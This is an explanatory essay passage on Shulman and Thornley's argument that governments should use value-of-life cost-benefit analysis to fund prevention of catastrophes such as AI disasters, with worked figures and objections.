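In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), the philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley offer a standard that both sides could apply. They argue that governments should treat catastrophes as they treat other threats to life, by comparing the cost of a measure with the value of the lives it would save. They conclude that governments doing this consistently would spend far more than they do now on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. Because the argument counts only people alive today, it avoids most of Jecker and colleagues' criticism of longtermism, which concerns how much we owe to people who don't exist yet.

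US agencies value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million, and about 340 million people live in the country. On a rough calculation using $10 million per death, a $10 billion safety programme is worth its cost if it prevents 1,000 expected deaths, which means cutting the chance that everyone dies by about one in 340,000. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% should therefore support the programme if it would remove 0.003% of that risk, and even a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.01% should support it if it would remove about 3% of it.

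Shulman and Thornley also think advocates should argue from cost-benefit analysis rather than from the interests of future generations. Citizens of a democracy already accept cost-benefit analysis for roads and medicines, but would probably refuse to make large sacrifices for people in the distant future. Shulman and Thornley think policies based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce the danger almost as much as policies based on the interests of future generations.

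One objection is that nobody knows what a $10 billion programme would achieve. The calculation only shows how small an effect would justify the spending, and some safety work might do harm by encouraging a company to launch. Another objection is that the price of a life comes mostly from how people trade money against small risks, such as the extra pay they want for dangerous jobs. Applying it to the whole of a 10% risk gives $340 trillion, more than ten times what the American economy produces in a year, so nobody could pay it. The price suits a programme that changes each person's risk by one in 340,000 better.

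The method also undercounts harms other than death. An algorithm that wrongly refuses loans to poor families may kill nobody, and a government that compared only deaths would spend nothing on correcting it. Heinzerling made the same complaint about environmental rules. Critics who fear that concern about extinction will draw attention away from present harms therefore have some reason to distrust the method, unless the government also puts a value on fair treatment.

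Applied evenly, the rule would commit AI campaigners to supporting pandemic defences and arms control whenever those saved more lives for the money. It also makes banning AI much harder to justify than funding safety research, because a ban delays the benefits. Suppose 500,000 more Americans would die if a year's delay made cures arrive later. The delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of everyone's death by at least 0.15 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could easily believe that it would. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.01% should oppose the delay even if it removed the danger completely, but she would still have reason to help fund the research.
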